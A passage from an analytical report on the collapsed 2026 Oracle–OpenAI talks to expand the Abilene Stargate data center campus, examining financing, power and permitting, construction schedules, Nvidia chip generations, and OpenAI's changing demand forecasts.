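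In early 2026, the credit rating agencies S&P and Moody's rated Oracle BBB and Baa2, respectively. Both grades are two steps above "junk", the level at which many investors stop buying a company's bonds. Both agencies also had a negative outlook on Oracle, a warning that a downgrade was possible. Oracle warns that a downgrade could also affect the terms or availability of data center leases and require it to put up more collateral, meaning assets that the other side can claim if Oracle does not pay.

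Banks, meanwhile, were still willing to lend to Oracle. On 6 March, the day Bloomberg reported the end of the Abilene talks, Oracle replaced a $6 billion credit line with one of $10 billion. It pays between 0.875 and 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate on anything it borrows, depending on its credit rating. But the credit line is for general purposes, so it gives little indication of the terms a bank would have wanted for a construction loan tied to one building and, indirectly, to one customer.

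When Oracle announced the February plan, it also said that it did not expect to issue any more bonds in 2026 beyond that plan. A new site would therefore have had to compete with existing projects for the same money, unless Oracle issued more bonds after all or got someone else to pay. The timing eased the problem a little, because the chips for the expansion would not have been needed until about 2027, but Oracle would have had to sign the lease well before then.

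Oracle's shareholders were watching such commitments closely. Oracle reports that an investor has brought a proposed class action, on behalf of a group of shareholders, against the company, some of its officers and a director. The suit alleges that they violated securities law in connection with a fall in the share price. This is probably the disclosure lawsuit that Tom's Hardware mentioned. The allegations are unproven and nothing connects them to the expansion site, but they gave Oracle a reason to be careful about taking on another long lease before it could explain to investors how it would pay.

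### What a higher interest rate would have cost

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a change in interest rates would matter. It is an illustration, since nobody has published the loan terms for the expansion. Epoch AI projects a capital cost of $25.5 billion for the two buildings that Microsoft later took. If the companies had borrowed all of it and repaid nothing in the first year, one extra percentage point of interest would have cost:

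$25.5 billion × 0.01 = $255 million a year

The half-point rise in Oracle's ten-year rate would have added about $128 million on the same assumption.

The estimate is too high because the owners would have paid for part of the buildings in cash. But the $25.5 billion may be too low. The existing campus reportedly cost $55 billion for 824 MW of IT power, with $15 billion for the venture and $40 billion for the chips. At the same cost per megawatt, the 672 MW that Microsoft took would cost about $45 billion, and each extra percentage point of interest would add $450 million a year. Chip prices and building designs have changed since the first campus, so the actual figures could be much higher or lower.

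Either amount is small next to the revenue Oracle could have expected. OpenAI's contract, at $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 GW, works out to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, or $8 billion a year for a 600 MW expansion. An extra $255 million would take about 3% of that, and $450 million less than 6%. The loss would have mattered, particularly if Oracle's profit on the contract was thin, but one extra percentage point of interest seems unlikely to have made a worthwhile project impossible on its own.

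The question of who would pay if OpenAI left involved much more money. At the existing campus's cost per megawatt, the two new buildings would have cost about $12 billion, excluding chips. Five years into a 15-year lease, most of that would still have been owed. Crusoe's lenders would have wanted Oracle to be liable for it, and Oracle would have had good reason to want a longer commitment from OpenAI or more money in advance. If financing did hold up the talks, a dispute over this risk is a more likely reason than the interest rate, although no source has described such a dispute.

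### Prepaid and customer-supplied chips

Oracle responded to worries about its debt by having customers pay for the chips. In results published on 10 March 2026, four days after Bloomberg's report, Oracle said that its remaining performance obligations had grown by $29 billion in the quarter. Most of the growth came from large AI contracts for which it did not expect to raise any more money. Customers under these contracts either pay Oracle in advance to buy the chips or buy the chips themselves and give them to Oracle to install and run.

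According to Gerut, Magouyrk told investors that this let Oracle keep expanding "without any negative cash flow", but Magouyrk was referring to the new contracts. Oracle as a whole was still spending far more than it took in, because most of its earlier contracts left it to finance the chips.

Chips are the largest cost of a site like Abilene. If a customer had supplied its own chips at the existing campus, Oracle would have avoided spending some $40 billion, but it would still have owed the landlord rent for 15 years. A customer that has paid for its own chips is less likely to abandon them after a year or two, which makes the lease safer. However, the chips will wear out or become outdated long before the lease ends.

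It also shifts the financing to the customer. OpenAI would have had to find tens of billions of dollars itself, or persuade investors or Nvidia to provide it. According to CNBC's sources, OpenAI no longer wanted to provide "funding". That could have included money up front, although no outlet reported that Oracle asked for any at Abilene.

By June customers were covering more of the cost. In its full-year results, Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. This figure is not directly comparable with the $29 billion from March, which was the growth in the full value of signed contracts, because it counts only hardware and includes earlier deals. Little of the $75 billion had arrived as cash. The annual report records $4.6 billion of prepayments that Oracle received in the year far enough ahead of delivery to account for them partly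 as loans from its customers. That sum would not include shorter-term prepayments, and chips that customers supply themselves never pass through Oracle's accounts as cash.

Oracle still planned to raise about $40 billion in the year to May 2027, half of it by selling new shares on the stock market. It repeated that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026. When Oracle (2026) published its next results on 10 September, it had sold all $20 billion of the shares. These sales, together with the bonds and preferred stock from February, completed the $50 billion plan in about seven months. Oracle had also signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts, which brought its remaining performance obligations to $664 billion. It said these contracts would not add to its need for capital.

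Oracle's operations generated $23 billion of cash in that quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but free cash flow was still negative $5 billion. Over the preceding 12 months the shortfall was about $28 billion, more than in March. Customers were paying for a growing share of Oracle's equipment, but its own spending had also grown.

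## Power, construction and reliability at Abilene

According to reports in March 2026, electricity for the expansion site was about a year away. A data center earns nothing until it has electricity, cooling and chips, so before signing anything, Oracle and Crusoe's lenders would have wanted to know when the new buildings could start earning money.

### What a building needs before it can run

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for use in the buildings. The power can come from the public grid, which the nonprofit Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates across most of the state, or from on-site generation, a power plant built at the data center. Pitcock (2026) wrote in *Oracle AI Infrastructure in 2026 and Our Commitment to Local Communities* that Oracle's AI sites either have their own power plants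 on or near the campus or draw on a local grid that Oracle pays to upgrade.

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At Abilene, liquid in a closed loop carries this heat from the chips to chillers, large units topped with rows of fans, which release the heat into the outside air. Oracle expected to need about 12,625 gallons of water per building each year to maintain the loop, around an eighth of what an average American household uses.

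Crusoe first builds each data center's shell, then fits it out with data halls and offices. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a state accessibility filing, lists the cost of one Abilene shell as $292 million. The fit-outs cost $384 million each. Oracle then brings in the racks of chips, which took about three months in the first building. Deliveries began in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully operational by 26 September, 16 months after land clearing began.

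### The campus's power supply

The Abilene campus draws grid power through two substations. The 200 MW substation dates from 2022, two years before work on the AI campus began. The 1 GW substation was unfinished in September 2025 and looked nearly complete in January 2026.

Epoch AI considers the smaller substation large enough for the first two buildings. However, its *Methodology* estimates each building's facility power, including cooling and losses, at 147 MW, so the two would need 294 MW at full load. On that estimate, they could not have run at full load until the larger substation or the site's gas plant supplied the difference.

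The gas plant has 10 turbines and a capacity of 360 MW, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, Floodlight's investigation into how Texas data centers get permission for their power plants. Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup power. Oracle had said in a September 2025 fact sheet that the plant would "ultimately" serve as backup, which leaves open the possibility that it would first help to run the buildings. The permits allow the turbines to run continuously, and Floodlight's thermal images from late March 2026 show one of them running, though that could have been a routine test.

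The 360 MW plant is too small to back up the whole campus. At 147 MW per building, it would fully supply two buildings and part of a third. The site also has 62 backup diesel generators.

### Why the expansion needed its own supply

The existing campus uses nearly all the grid capacity at the site. Eight buildings at 147 MW each need about 1,180 MW, and the two substations together provide 1,200 MW. Two much larger buildings would therefore have required a new grid connection or another power plant.

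In 2025 the developers applied for permission to add 41 gas turbines and 18 generators at Abilene, according to Floodlight, so on-site generation was already part of the plan while Oracle and OpenAI were negotiating. When Crusoe later announced its deal with Microsoft, it put the capacity of the expansion's power plant at 900 MW.

Crusoe built the first 10 turbines under minor air permits, which Texas grants without public notice or an environmental study. The larger plant needed a major permit, which requires the best available pollution controls, an environmental review and a public comment period. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that applying in stages might violate the agency's policy of assessing a project as a whole. The state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), responded that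 it issues only permits that comply with the rules. The application was still pending when Floodlight published its investigation, after the Abilene talks had collapsed.

Construction was also at an early stage. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 2 November 2025, and the work was still going on in mid-January. State filings give these completion dates for the site:

| Part of the expansion | Completion date in the filing | Time after the talks collapsed |
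| --- | --- | --- |
| Campus core building | 18 June 2027 | 15 months |
| First data center building | 17 September 2027 | 18 months |
| Second data center building | 11 November 2027 | 20 months |

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered a filing for the core building, a single-storey structure of about 126,000 square feet, on 17 December 2025, before the talks collapsed. Zabalist, a website that republishes such filings, gives the same registration date for the second data center building. Oracle and OpenAI were presumably considering a similar timetable, with the first building ready in the autumn of 2027.

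That is later than the "about a year" that CNBC and The Information reported from unnamed sources in March 2026. The sources may have meant the arrival of power, which Crusoe would need before it could test and finish the buildings. Or they may have expected Crusoe to match its earlier pace. The first building took sixteen months from the start of land clearing, and the same schedule would have ended in March 2027, exactly a year after the reports. But the new buildings are 50% larger than the old ones, so they could easily take longer. In either case, OpenAI would have had to wait until at least 2027, by which time Nvidia expected to be selling its next generation of chips.

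The research company Industrial Info Resources had listed two further Abilene buildings as cancelled since September 2025 (Funderburk, 2026, *Flagship Stargate Data Center Campus Expansion in Texas is Questioned*). This is hard to reconcile with the land clearing in November and the filings in December, but the listing may refer to an older design. In January 2025 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that ten buildings were under construction at Abilene, although Crusoe was building only eight (Zitron, *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*).

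### Texas's restrictions on data centers

Texas began restricting data centers in June 2026, three months after the talks collapsed, so the restrictions cannot have caused the collapse. They could still delay the expansion that Crusoe is now building for Microsoft.

*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how Governor Greg Abbott tightened the rules for data centers in three steps as public opposition grew before the November election. In June, he ordered the grid authorities to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure that serves them. On 3 August, he stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid until ERCOT and the state's utility regulator had audited them. On 21 September, he told TCEQ to stop issuing permits to data centers.

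The August order applied to projects still "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The existing campus already had its grid connection, and a site with its own power plant may not need one to open. Observers disagreed about how the order would affect projects under construction. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center* presumed the effect would be small, while Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warned that the order would disrupt work already under way.

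The September order was more likely to affect the expansion, because a gas plant needs an air permit. If TCEQ had not ruled on the application for the 41 turbines by then, the order would have delayed it by about eight weeks.

After the order, TCEQ approved one permit for Crusoe, a stormwater permit for construction at its Abilene campus. It was among 35 permitting actions for data centers that the watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen identified from the weeks after 21 September, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. The eight existing buildings all had roofs by then, so the permit may well have been for the expansion, though the report does not distinguish the two sites. TCEQ then suspended the permits it had issued since the order and shut down its automatic filing system, according to Sundeen (2026), in *Despite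 Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*.

TCEQ resumed its reviews in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The reviews may soon stop again. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium after she takes office in January 2027, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). A new moratorium would matter most if Crusoe still lacked a permit by then.

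### The winter outage

In early 2026, winter weather affected some of the liquid cooling machinery at the Abilene campus, and data center buildings went offline for days, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's article of 6 March. The text in Insurance Journal does not give the date of the outage, the number of buildings or the part that failed.

Epoch AI estimated that only two buildings were fully operational that winter, although Tom's Hardware later wrote that the weather had taken "several buildings" offline. Bloomberg's sources spoke of "buildings" in the plural, so the outage probably hit both, and OpenAI may have temporarily lost most of its computing capacity at Abilene.

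More backup power would not have prevented the outage, because chips that run this hot have to shut down when the cooling stops, even if they still have electricity. The chillers stand outdoors, where cold weather can damage pipes or equipment, but no source has explained what happened at Abilene.

Zitron expects the completed campus to bring in around $10 billion a year, or $1.25 billion per building. At that rate, two buildings would earn about $7 million a day, which is a rough estimate of the revenue lost while both are offline. Whether OpenAI could withhold payment during an outage depends on its contract with Oracle, which is not public.

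An outage would understandably strain relations between Oracle and Crusoe, because the cooling is on Crusoe's side of the project and the idle chips belonged to Oracle. Neither company confirmed or denied the outage in the statements they gave Bloomberg about their relationship. On 8 March, Oracle called two buildings "completely operational", which implied that they were running again.

There is little reason to think the outage ended the expansion talks. A company that no longer trusted Crusoe's cooling could have asked for a different design or stricter terms. Within three weeks of the report, Microsoft agreed to have Crusoe build on the same land. The outage did, however, give OpenAI a reason to be cautious about putting more of its computing in one place.

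### How Epoch AI dates a building

Oracle has published few dates for individual buildings, so the best record of progress comes from Epoch AI, which estimates when each building became fully operational. Epoch AI buys satellite images, looks for signs such as cleared land, roofs and chillers, and compares these with state filings and company statements.

Satellite images show unfinished construction more clearly than working computers, because the roof hides the racks of chips, so Epoch AI relies on indirect evidence. In March 2026 it judged that the third and fourth buildings were probably not yet in full use, because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. After Oracle's post of 22 April implied that only two buildings were running, Epoch allowed another month for the next two.

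It estimated dates for the last two buildings by comparing construction progress. In March, the eighth building looked roughly as the third had in September 2025, about seven months before the date Epoch AI then estimated for the third. Adding seven months gave early November for the eighth. Epoch AI has since moved its estimate for the third building to late May, which would put the eighth in late November by the same method.

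Epoch AI gives no margin of error for its dates, but its revisions give some idea of how far off they can be. In April it moved its opening dates back by almost two months for the third and fourth buildings and by four months for the last two. Its power estimates are more certain, at least for Abilene. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and for Abilene it could compare six estimates of facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

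### Was the existing campus on schedule?

Oracle said in March and again in April 2026 that the campus was on schedule, but did not say when it was due to be finished. Outsiders had seen several target dates by then.

The earliest date was the end of 2025. According to Zitron, Lancium, the landowner, promised in a May 2025 presentation that 1.2 GW of data centers would be online by then. But Floodlight reports that promotional material from the same month said the developers had contracts to secure 1.2 GW of power by the end of the year. If Floodlight is right, this was a target for the electricity supply, and the buildings could have come later.

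The next target was mid-2026 for all eight buildings, according to Connect CRE's *Early Phase of Abilene AI Project Up and Running*. In January, Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) reported that completion was due by the end of the year, but Tom's Hardware was still giving the mid-2026 date in March 2026.

The filings give fit-out dates for the buildings, and these can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates of when they became operational. The table omits Building 5 because the only date available is for its shell.

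| Building | Fit-out due | Operational, according to Epoch AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | Less than a month |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 24 December 2025 | None, but Epoch AI used the filing's date |
| 3 and 4 | 21 March 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 2 months |
| 6 | 26 May 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Up to 3.5 months |
| 7 | 2 June 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 5 months |
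| 8 | 22 June 2026 | 1 November 2026 | Just over 4 months |

The gaps suggest that Crusoe and Oracle fell further behind as they moved through the campus. But a fit-out date marks the end of construction work, so some of each gap may be the time Oracle needed to install the chips. The filings are also rough plans. Several schedule the fit-out to end exactly one year after it starts, and the dates for Building 6 contradict each other. One filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation has the fit-out due in May 2026, but another has the shell finished seven months later, on 21 December. Oracle had the building by 10 September, between those two dates.

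On the 10 September earnings call, Magouyrk announced the delivery of six buildings. The chip deliveries support the announcement. According to 龙's Chinese report on the call, *甲骨文电话会*, Oracle delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the quarter from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 from March to May and 200,000 over the six months. At 50,000 chips per building, 200,000 is enough for four buildings, which matches the increase from two to six.

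Epoch AI's date for Buildings 3 and 4 seems slightly early, based on the same figures. Unless Oracle had delivered some of the chips for these buildings before March, 69,000 chips would have filled one building and less than half of the other by the end of May.

Zitron, one of the project's harshest critics, wrote in spring 2026 that Oracle was "most decidedly not" on schedule, because only two buildings had power. Sources familiar with Oracle's infrastructure had told Zitron that the third building contained hardly any equipment and that the campus could not be finished before April 2027. Zitron was right that Oracle would miss the mid-2026 target, but the April 2027 forecast now looks too pessimistic. Oracle delivered four more buildings in less than five months after its April post, and Magouyrk said in September that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene.

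On the September call, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. On 20 November it described the campus as nearly complete, according to *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026). This suggests Epoch AI's estimate of 1 November was also a little early, although the unfinished work may have been outside the data halls.

Oracle's claim is therefore true only if its schedule ran to the end of 2026. If the schedule ended in mid-2026, the last two buildings were at least four months late. That delay is modest for a project of this size, but it was significant for a customer deciding whether to order more capacity from the same developer. Epoch AI's dates for the expansion come from the same kind of filings. If Crusoe also misses those dates by two to five months, the first of the new buildings will open between November 2027 and February 2028, and the second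 between January and April 2028.

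## New chips and OpenAI's changing forecasts

Unnamed sources cited by CNBC and The Information attributed OpenAI's decision to timing. OpenAI expected to have newer chips in larger clusters elsewhere by the time the expansion site had power. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on a single task.

Nvidia releases new AI chips about once a year, but a data center takes one to two years to build. According to this argument, the expansion would therefore have opened with Blackwell, the generation in the existing campus, when Nvidia was already selling its successor, Vera Rubin, and OpenAI preferred to put Rubin chips elsewhere. Nvidia's release schedule and the construction times are easy to check, and both support the argument. There is much less evidence that the expansion would have opened with Blackwell.

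### Yearly chips and two-year buildings

When the talks collapsed, Nvidia was planning to ship Rubin in the second half of 2026, an improved version called Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin arrived on time, and by 22 July its racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*. In its first quarter of sales, Rubin brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

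The later dates are less certain. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) mentions rumors that Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, would slip from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was "intact", but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not address the rumors.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. The first building at Abilene took 16 months. The two expansion buildings will take about 22 and 24 months, based on the dates in the state filings.

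A company that picks its chips when it starts clearing land will therefore usually see at least one newer generation go on sale before the building opens. This is true everywhere, including at the sites OpenAI preferred, so it counts against Abilene only if those sites were closer to opening, or if they could take Rubin and the expansion could not.

### Blackwell and Rubin compared

Epoch AI's estimates show how much the choice of chip mattered. They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would do the same work. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above them.

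| | Existing campus | Expansion site, projected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Blackwell | Rubin |
| Capacity, H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 | 1,481,000 |
| IT power | 824 MW | 672 MW |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Capacity per MW, H100-equivalents | 1,237 | 2,204 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $31,000 | about $17,000 |

Each megawatt supports about 1.8 times as much computing with Rubin as with Blackwell, so the two new buildings would have 45% more computing capacity than the eight old ones while using 18% less power.

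The gap in cost is less informative than it looks because Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at every site, whatever chips it uses. In its estimates, computing gets cheaper only because each megawatt provides more of it. About $26 billion of the $38 billion is for servers and networks, and if Rubin hardware cost a little over twice that much per gigawatt, the cost advantage would disappear. Nvidia may well charge more by the time the expansion opens, since Shilov reports that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, which covers most of 2027. Rubin would still provide more computing per megawatt at any price, which may matter more at a site short of electricity.

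A gain of 1.8 times is also about what a buyer could have expected. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers per watt had improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Over two years that comes to:

1.34 × 1.34 = 1.80

The campus's first building opened in September 2025, also two years before the date in the filings for the first building of the expansion.

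Nvidia advertises much larger gains. According to StorageReview, it says a single Rubin chip is five times as fast as Blackwell at inference (running a finished model) and 3.5 times as fast at training. Participants in spenvo's online thread *OpenAI is walking away from expanding its Stargate data center with Oracle* found the fivefold figure hard to believe. One calculated that performance per watt had grown by only about 34% per generation between two earlier Nvidia chips.

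The figures can all be correct, because they measure different things. Nvidia's two multiples are for one chip working with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than longer ones but faster to process. The H100-equivalent uses 8-bit numbers, because Epoch AI believes most training of leading models uses them. Nvidia's multiples also leave out the extra electricity a Rubin chip needs.

The steps from Nvidia's multiple to Epoch AI's can be worked out from published figures:

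1. NVIDIA gives 700 exaflops of 8-bit training performance for 40,000 Rubin chips, or 17.5 petaflops each. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.)
2. Epoch AI's estimate for one building at the existing campus, with 50,000 chips, implies about 5 petaflops for each Blackwell chip. Rubin is therefore 3.5 times as fast per chip.
3. At 17.5 petaflops each, Epoch AI's projection for the expansion implies about 167,000 Rubin chips. Dividing 672 MW among them gives 4.0 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. The same division gives 2.1 kilowatts for Blackwell.
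4. A Rubin chip does 3.5 times the work on a little under twice the power, so each megawatt does about 1.8 times as much.

Nvidia is more optimistic about power. Its model 100 MW data center holds 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that density, each megawatt would support almost 2.9 times as much computing as at the existing campus. Nvidia has an interest in presenting a favorable design, and a real site may not match it.

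Nvidia's most ambitious claim is that Rubin can produce ten times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from the same amount of power. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) repeats the company's claim. A chip writing an answer spends much of its time fetching data from memory and other chips, so faster memory and connections can raise its output by more than its arithmetic speed would suggest. Rubin racks have twice the internal bandwidth of Blackwell racks, according to StorageReview. But the gain depends on the model and how people use it, so the tenfold figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have gained across all its work.

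### Did the expansion have to use Blackwell?

Even by Epoch AI's cautious figure, OpenAI had a strong reason to prefer Rubin, but that doesn't mean it had to leave Abilene to get the chips.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, which cites Bloomberg, states most clearly that the expansion would have used Blackwell chips. It says that OpenAI planned to buy Rubin chips for a different data center "instead of expanding the current Blackwell generation". However, the article is unreliable on details. It describes the abandoned plan as six more buildings, apparently confusing the two planned buildings with the six still unfinished at the existing campus. Tom's Hardware also assumed that the expansion would hold Blackwell chips and argued that paying for them "just doesn't make sense commercially". Neither outlet cites a company statement about which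 chips the new buildings would use.

Blackwell is an unlikely choice for the expansion because Oracle already had Rubin racks running in July 2026, 14 months before the first expansion building is due. In October, Oracle and Nvidia announced plans to expand Oracle's Rubin systems to several gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). OpenAI could not have known in February that Rubin would arrive on time, but in September 2025 it had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of Rubin-generation systems. It presumably expected to put them in buildings like these.

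Epoch AI expects Microsoft to fill the same two buildings with Rubin chips, though Microsoft has not announced this. When a company has not named its chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the company is likely to own when the building opens. It would have expected Rubin for the same reason if Oracle had been the tenant.

Oracle replied that its data centers can take several generations of hardware. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders made the same objection. In the discussion that spenvo started, one participant pointed out that Amazon does not rebuild its data centers whenever Intel releases a new server chip. Another, who runs a small company that rents out AI models, suggested that Oracle could buy Rubin racks when they came out and install them in its new buildings.

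A rack of 72 Rubin chips and its supporting equipment needs about 290 kilowatts, compared with about 150 for Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. A finished hall that Crusoe designed for Blackwell might have too little cooling or wiring in each row, and Oracle would then have to space the racks further apart. Engineers can plan for the higher power demand from the start if the building hasn't been built yet.

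Crusoe seems to have done so. The new buildings are 50% larger than the old ones but will use more than three times the IT power, so each square foot has to handle about twice as much power. That is close to the difference in power between Rubin and Blackwell racks. Crusoe had filed plans for the site by December 2025, while Oracle and OpenAI were still negotiating. But it published the power figure only after Microsoft had taken over, and it may have changed the design in between.

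Oracle could still have tied the expansion to Blackwell by ordering the chips too early. The participant with the model rental company raised this possibility, but no outlet has reported such an order. Oracle's known order of 400,000 Blackwell chips leaves none for the expansion.

### Why another site could still be better

OpenAI could have had good reasons to go elsewhere even if Oracle had offered it Rubin at Abilene. The simplest is that a site with power in late 2026 could have used Rubin almost a year before the expansion opened. At the price OpenAI pays Oracle, a year of computing on 600 MW is worth about $8 billion, and a company short of capacity would rather have that computing sooner.

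An early site might also have been safer because Nvidia could not make enough Rubin chips for everyone at once. It was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by December 2026, according to 박. At that rate, the expansion's roughly 2,300 racks would take more than two months of Nvidia's entire output. The bank Nomura moved some of the Rubin deliveries it had forecast for 2026 into 2027 because of production constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. But a shortage in 2026 also weakens the case for hurrying, because a building earns nothing until its chips arrive.

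CNBC's sources also mentioned cluster size. Companies want large clusters mainly for training, which requires many chips to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. At that pace, the largest would have about 5 million by November 2027, when the second expansion building is due. The expansion would have less than a third of that, and the whole site, including the existing buildings, would have about half. A company that wanted one of the world's largest clusters by then would have had to look elsewhere.

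This comparison is a little unfair to Abilene, because Oracle does not treat each data center as a separate cluster. In October 2025 Oracle announced OCI Zettascale10, a network that links hundreds of thousands of chips across several data centers, and said the Abilene cluster was already built on it. OpenAI might have used such a network to combine the new buildings with the old ones or with other sites. But mixing Blackwell and Rubin chips in one training run is awkward because they have to stay synchronized. The faster chips may spend part of their time idle unless engineers give them more of the work.

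Price could also have been a problem. If other suppliers were offering Rubin capacity, OpenAI had little reason to pay Oracle a price that reflected the cost of Blackwell. But Oracle could have met that objection by buying Rubin, so the companies could have negotiated over price, and a disagreement about it would not have meant that the site was flawed.

OpenAI's reported preference for newer chips is therefore believable, but it explains the decision only together with the start date and the size of the site. Oracle could change its planned chips much more easily than Crusoe could deliver power a year earlier or make room for several more buildings.

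### OpenAI's targets from 2025 to spring 2026

Bloomberg's sources gave a different reason, OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting". An AI company must forecast demand because it needs to reserve buildings and power one to two years before it can use them. OpenAI has to estimate how many people will use its products by then, how much computing each will need and how large its training runs will be.

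Small forecasting errors grow quickly over that time. Suppose a company expects its need for computing to triple every year, but the need grows only 2.5 times a year. After two years, the company will have planned for nine times its original capacity but need only 6.25 times, so almost a third of the planned capacity will be idle.

OpenAI had reason to revise its estimates both up and down. Its annualized revenue, the yearly total implied by its latest sales, rose from roughly $6 billion to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. But it reportedly missed its internal target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of that year, as Estrada (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*.

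OpenAI has not published its internal forecasts, but its public targets and the plans it described to investors give some idea of how much those forecasts have changed.

| Date | Target or plan | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, 10 GW | Stargate announcement |
| July 2025 | 4.5 GW with Oracle, in addition to the Abilene campus | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW planned and over $400 billion in three years, with the full 10 GW to be secured by the end of 2025 | OpenAI |
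| Before February 2026 | More than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure "in the coming years" | OpenAI, as reported by Fortune |
| 20 February 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030 | Fortune's unnamed source |
| 29 April 2026 | Up to $600 billion by 2030 | Estrada |

Throughout 2025, the targets were raised or moved to earlier dates. In September, OpenAI said it was ahead of schedule and expected to "complete and surpass" its original $500 billion commitment. The companies planned the Abilene expansion during this period.

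By February 2026 OpenAI was giving investors a much smaller spending plan of $600 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported two weeks before Bloomberg's story about Abilene. If The Information was right that OpenAI had declined the expansion "several weeks" before 9 March, OpenAI did so at about the time it was presenting the smaller plan. The two decisions may have come from the same spending review, though no source connects them.

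OpenAI probably did not cut its planned spending by more than half when its figure changed from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. The smaller figure runs only to 2030, while Fortune gives no end date for the larger one, so some of the difference may be spending that OpenAI still plans for the 2030s. The figures may also count different things, since a commitment to infrastructure may not cover the same spending as a budget for computing.

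Even the smaller, $600 billion plan was large enough to include the expansion. OpenAI's September announcement implied roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $600 billion would pay for about 10.5 GW, and the 600 MW at Abilene would have been about 6% of that. This estimate is rough because OpenAI rents most of its computing and pays for it over several years. Still, OpenAI could have cut something else instead, so lower spending alone cannot explain why it gave up this expansion in particular.

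### How a changing forecast holds up a lease

The parties had to agree on a fixed amount of capacity for the lease, even though OpenAI's forecast could change every month. Crusoe needed to know how much power the tenant wanted at Abilene before it could size the buildings and the gas plant, and it had to list the turbines in its air permit application. The lenders needed to know the rent, and Oracle needed to know how many chips to buy. If OpenAI had changed its request by 100 MW, each of them would have had to redo part of its work, and the forecast could have changed again before they finished. OpenAI's stated plans changed several times during the more than six months of talks, so it is unsurprising that the negotiations "stretched on," as Bloomberg reported.

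Newer chips make the quantity even harder to settle. Suppose that OpenAI had asked for 600 MW in mid-2025 because it wanted the computing that Blackwell could provide with that much power. On Epoch AI's figures, that is about 742,000 H100-equivalents. With Rubin, the same amount of computing would need:

742,000 ÷ 2,204 = 337 MW

That is almost exactly the power of one of the two buildings. OpenAI could have kept its computing forecast and halved the power it needed by changing the chip. But AI companies have tended to use more efficient chips to do more work, so it might have kept the 600 MW and raised its computing forecast instead. OpenAI would have had to choose between these before anyone could sign a lease.

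If OpenAI had committed to 600 MW at the price it pays Oracle and then needed 20% less, it would have spent about $1.6 billion a year on idle computers. If it had committed to too little capacity, it might have had to limit what its users could do or delay training a model.

The companies could have reduced the risk by leasing one building and taking an option on the other. OpenAI would have had more time to decide. But Crusoe would have had to hold the second building for a customer that might never take it, and its lenders could not have counted on rent from that half of the project. No one has reported whether anyone proposed this.

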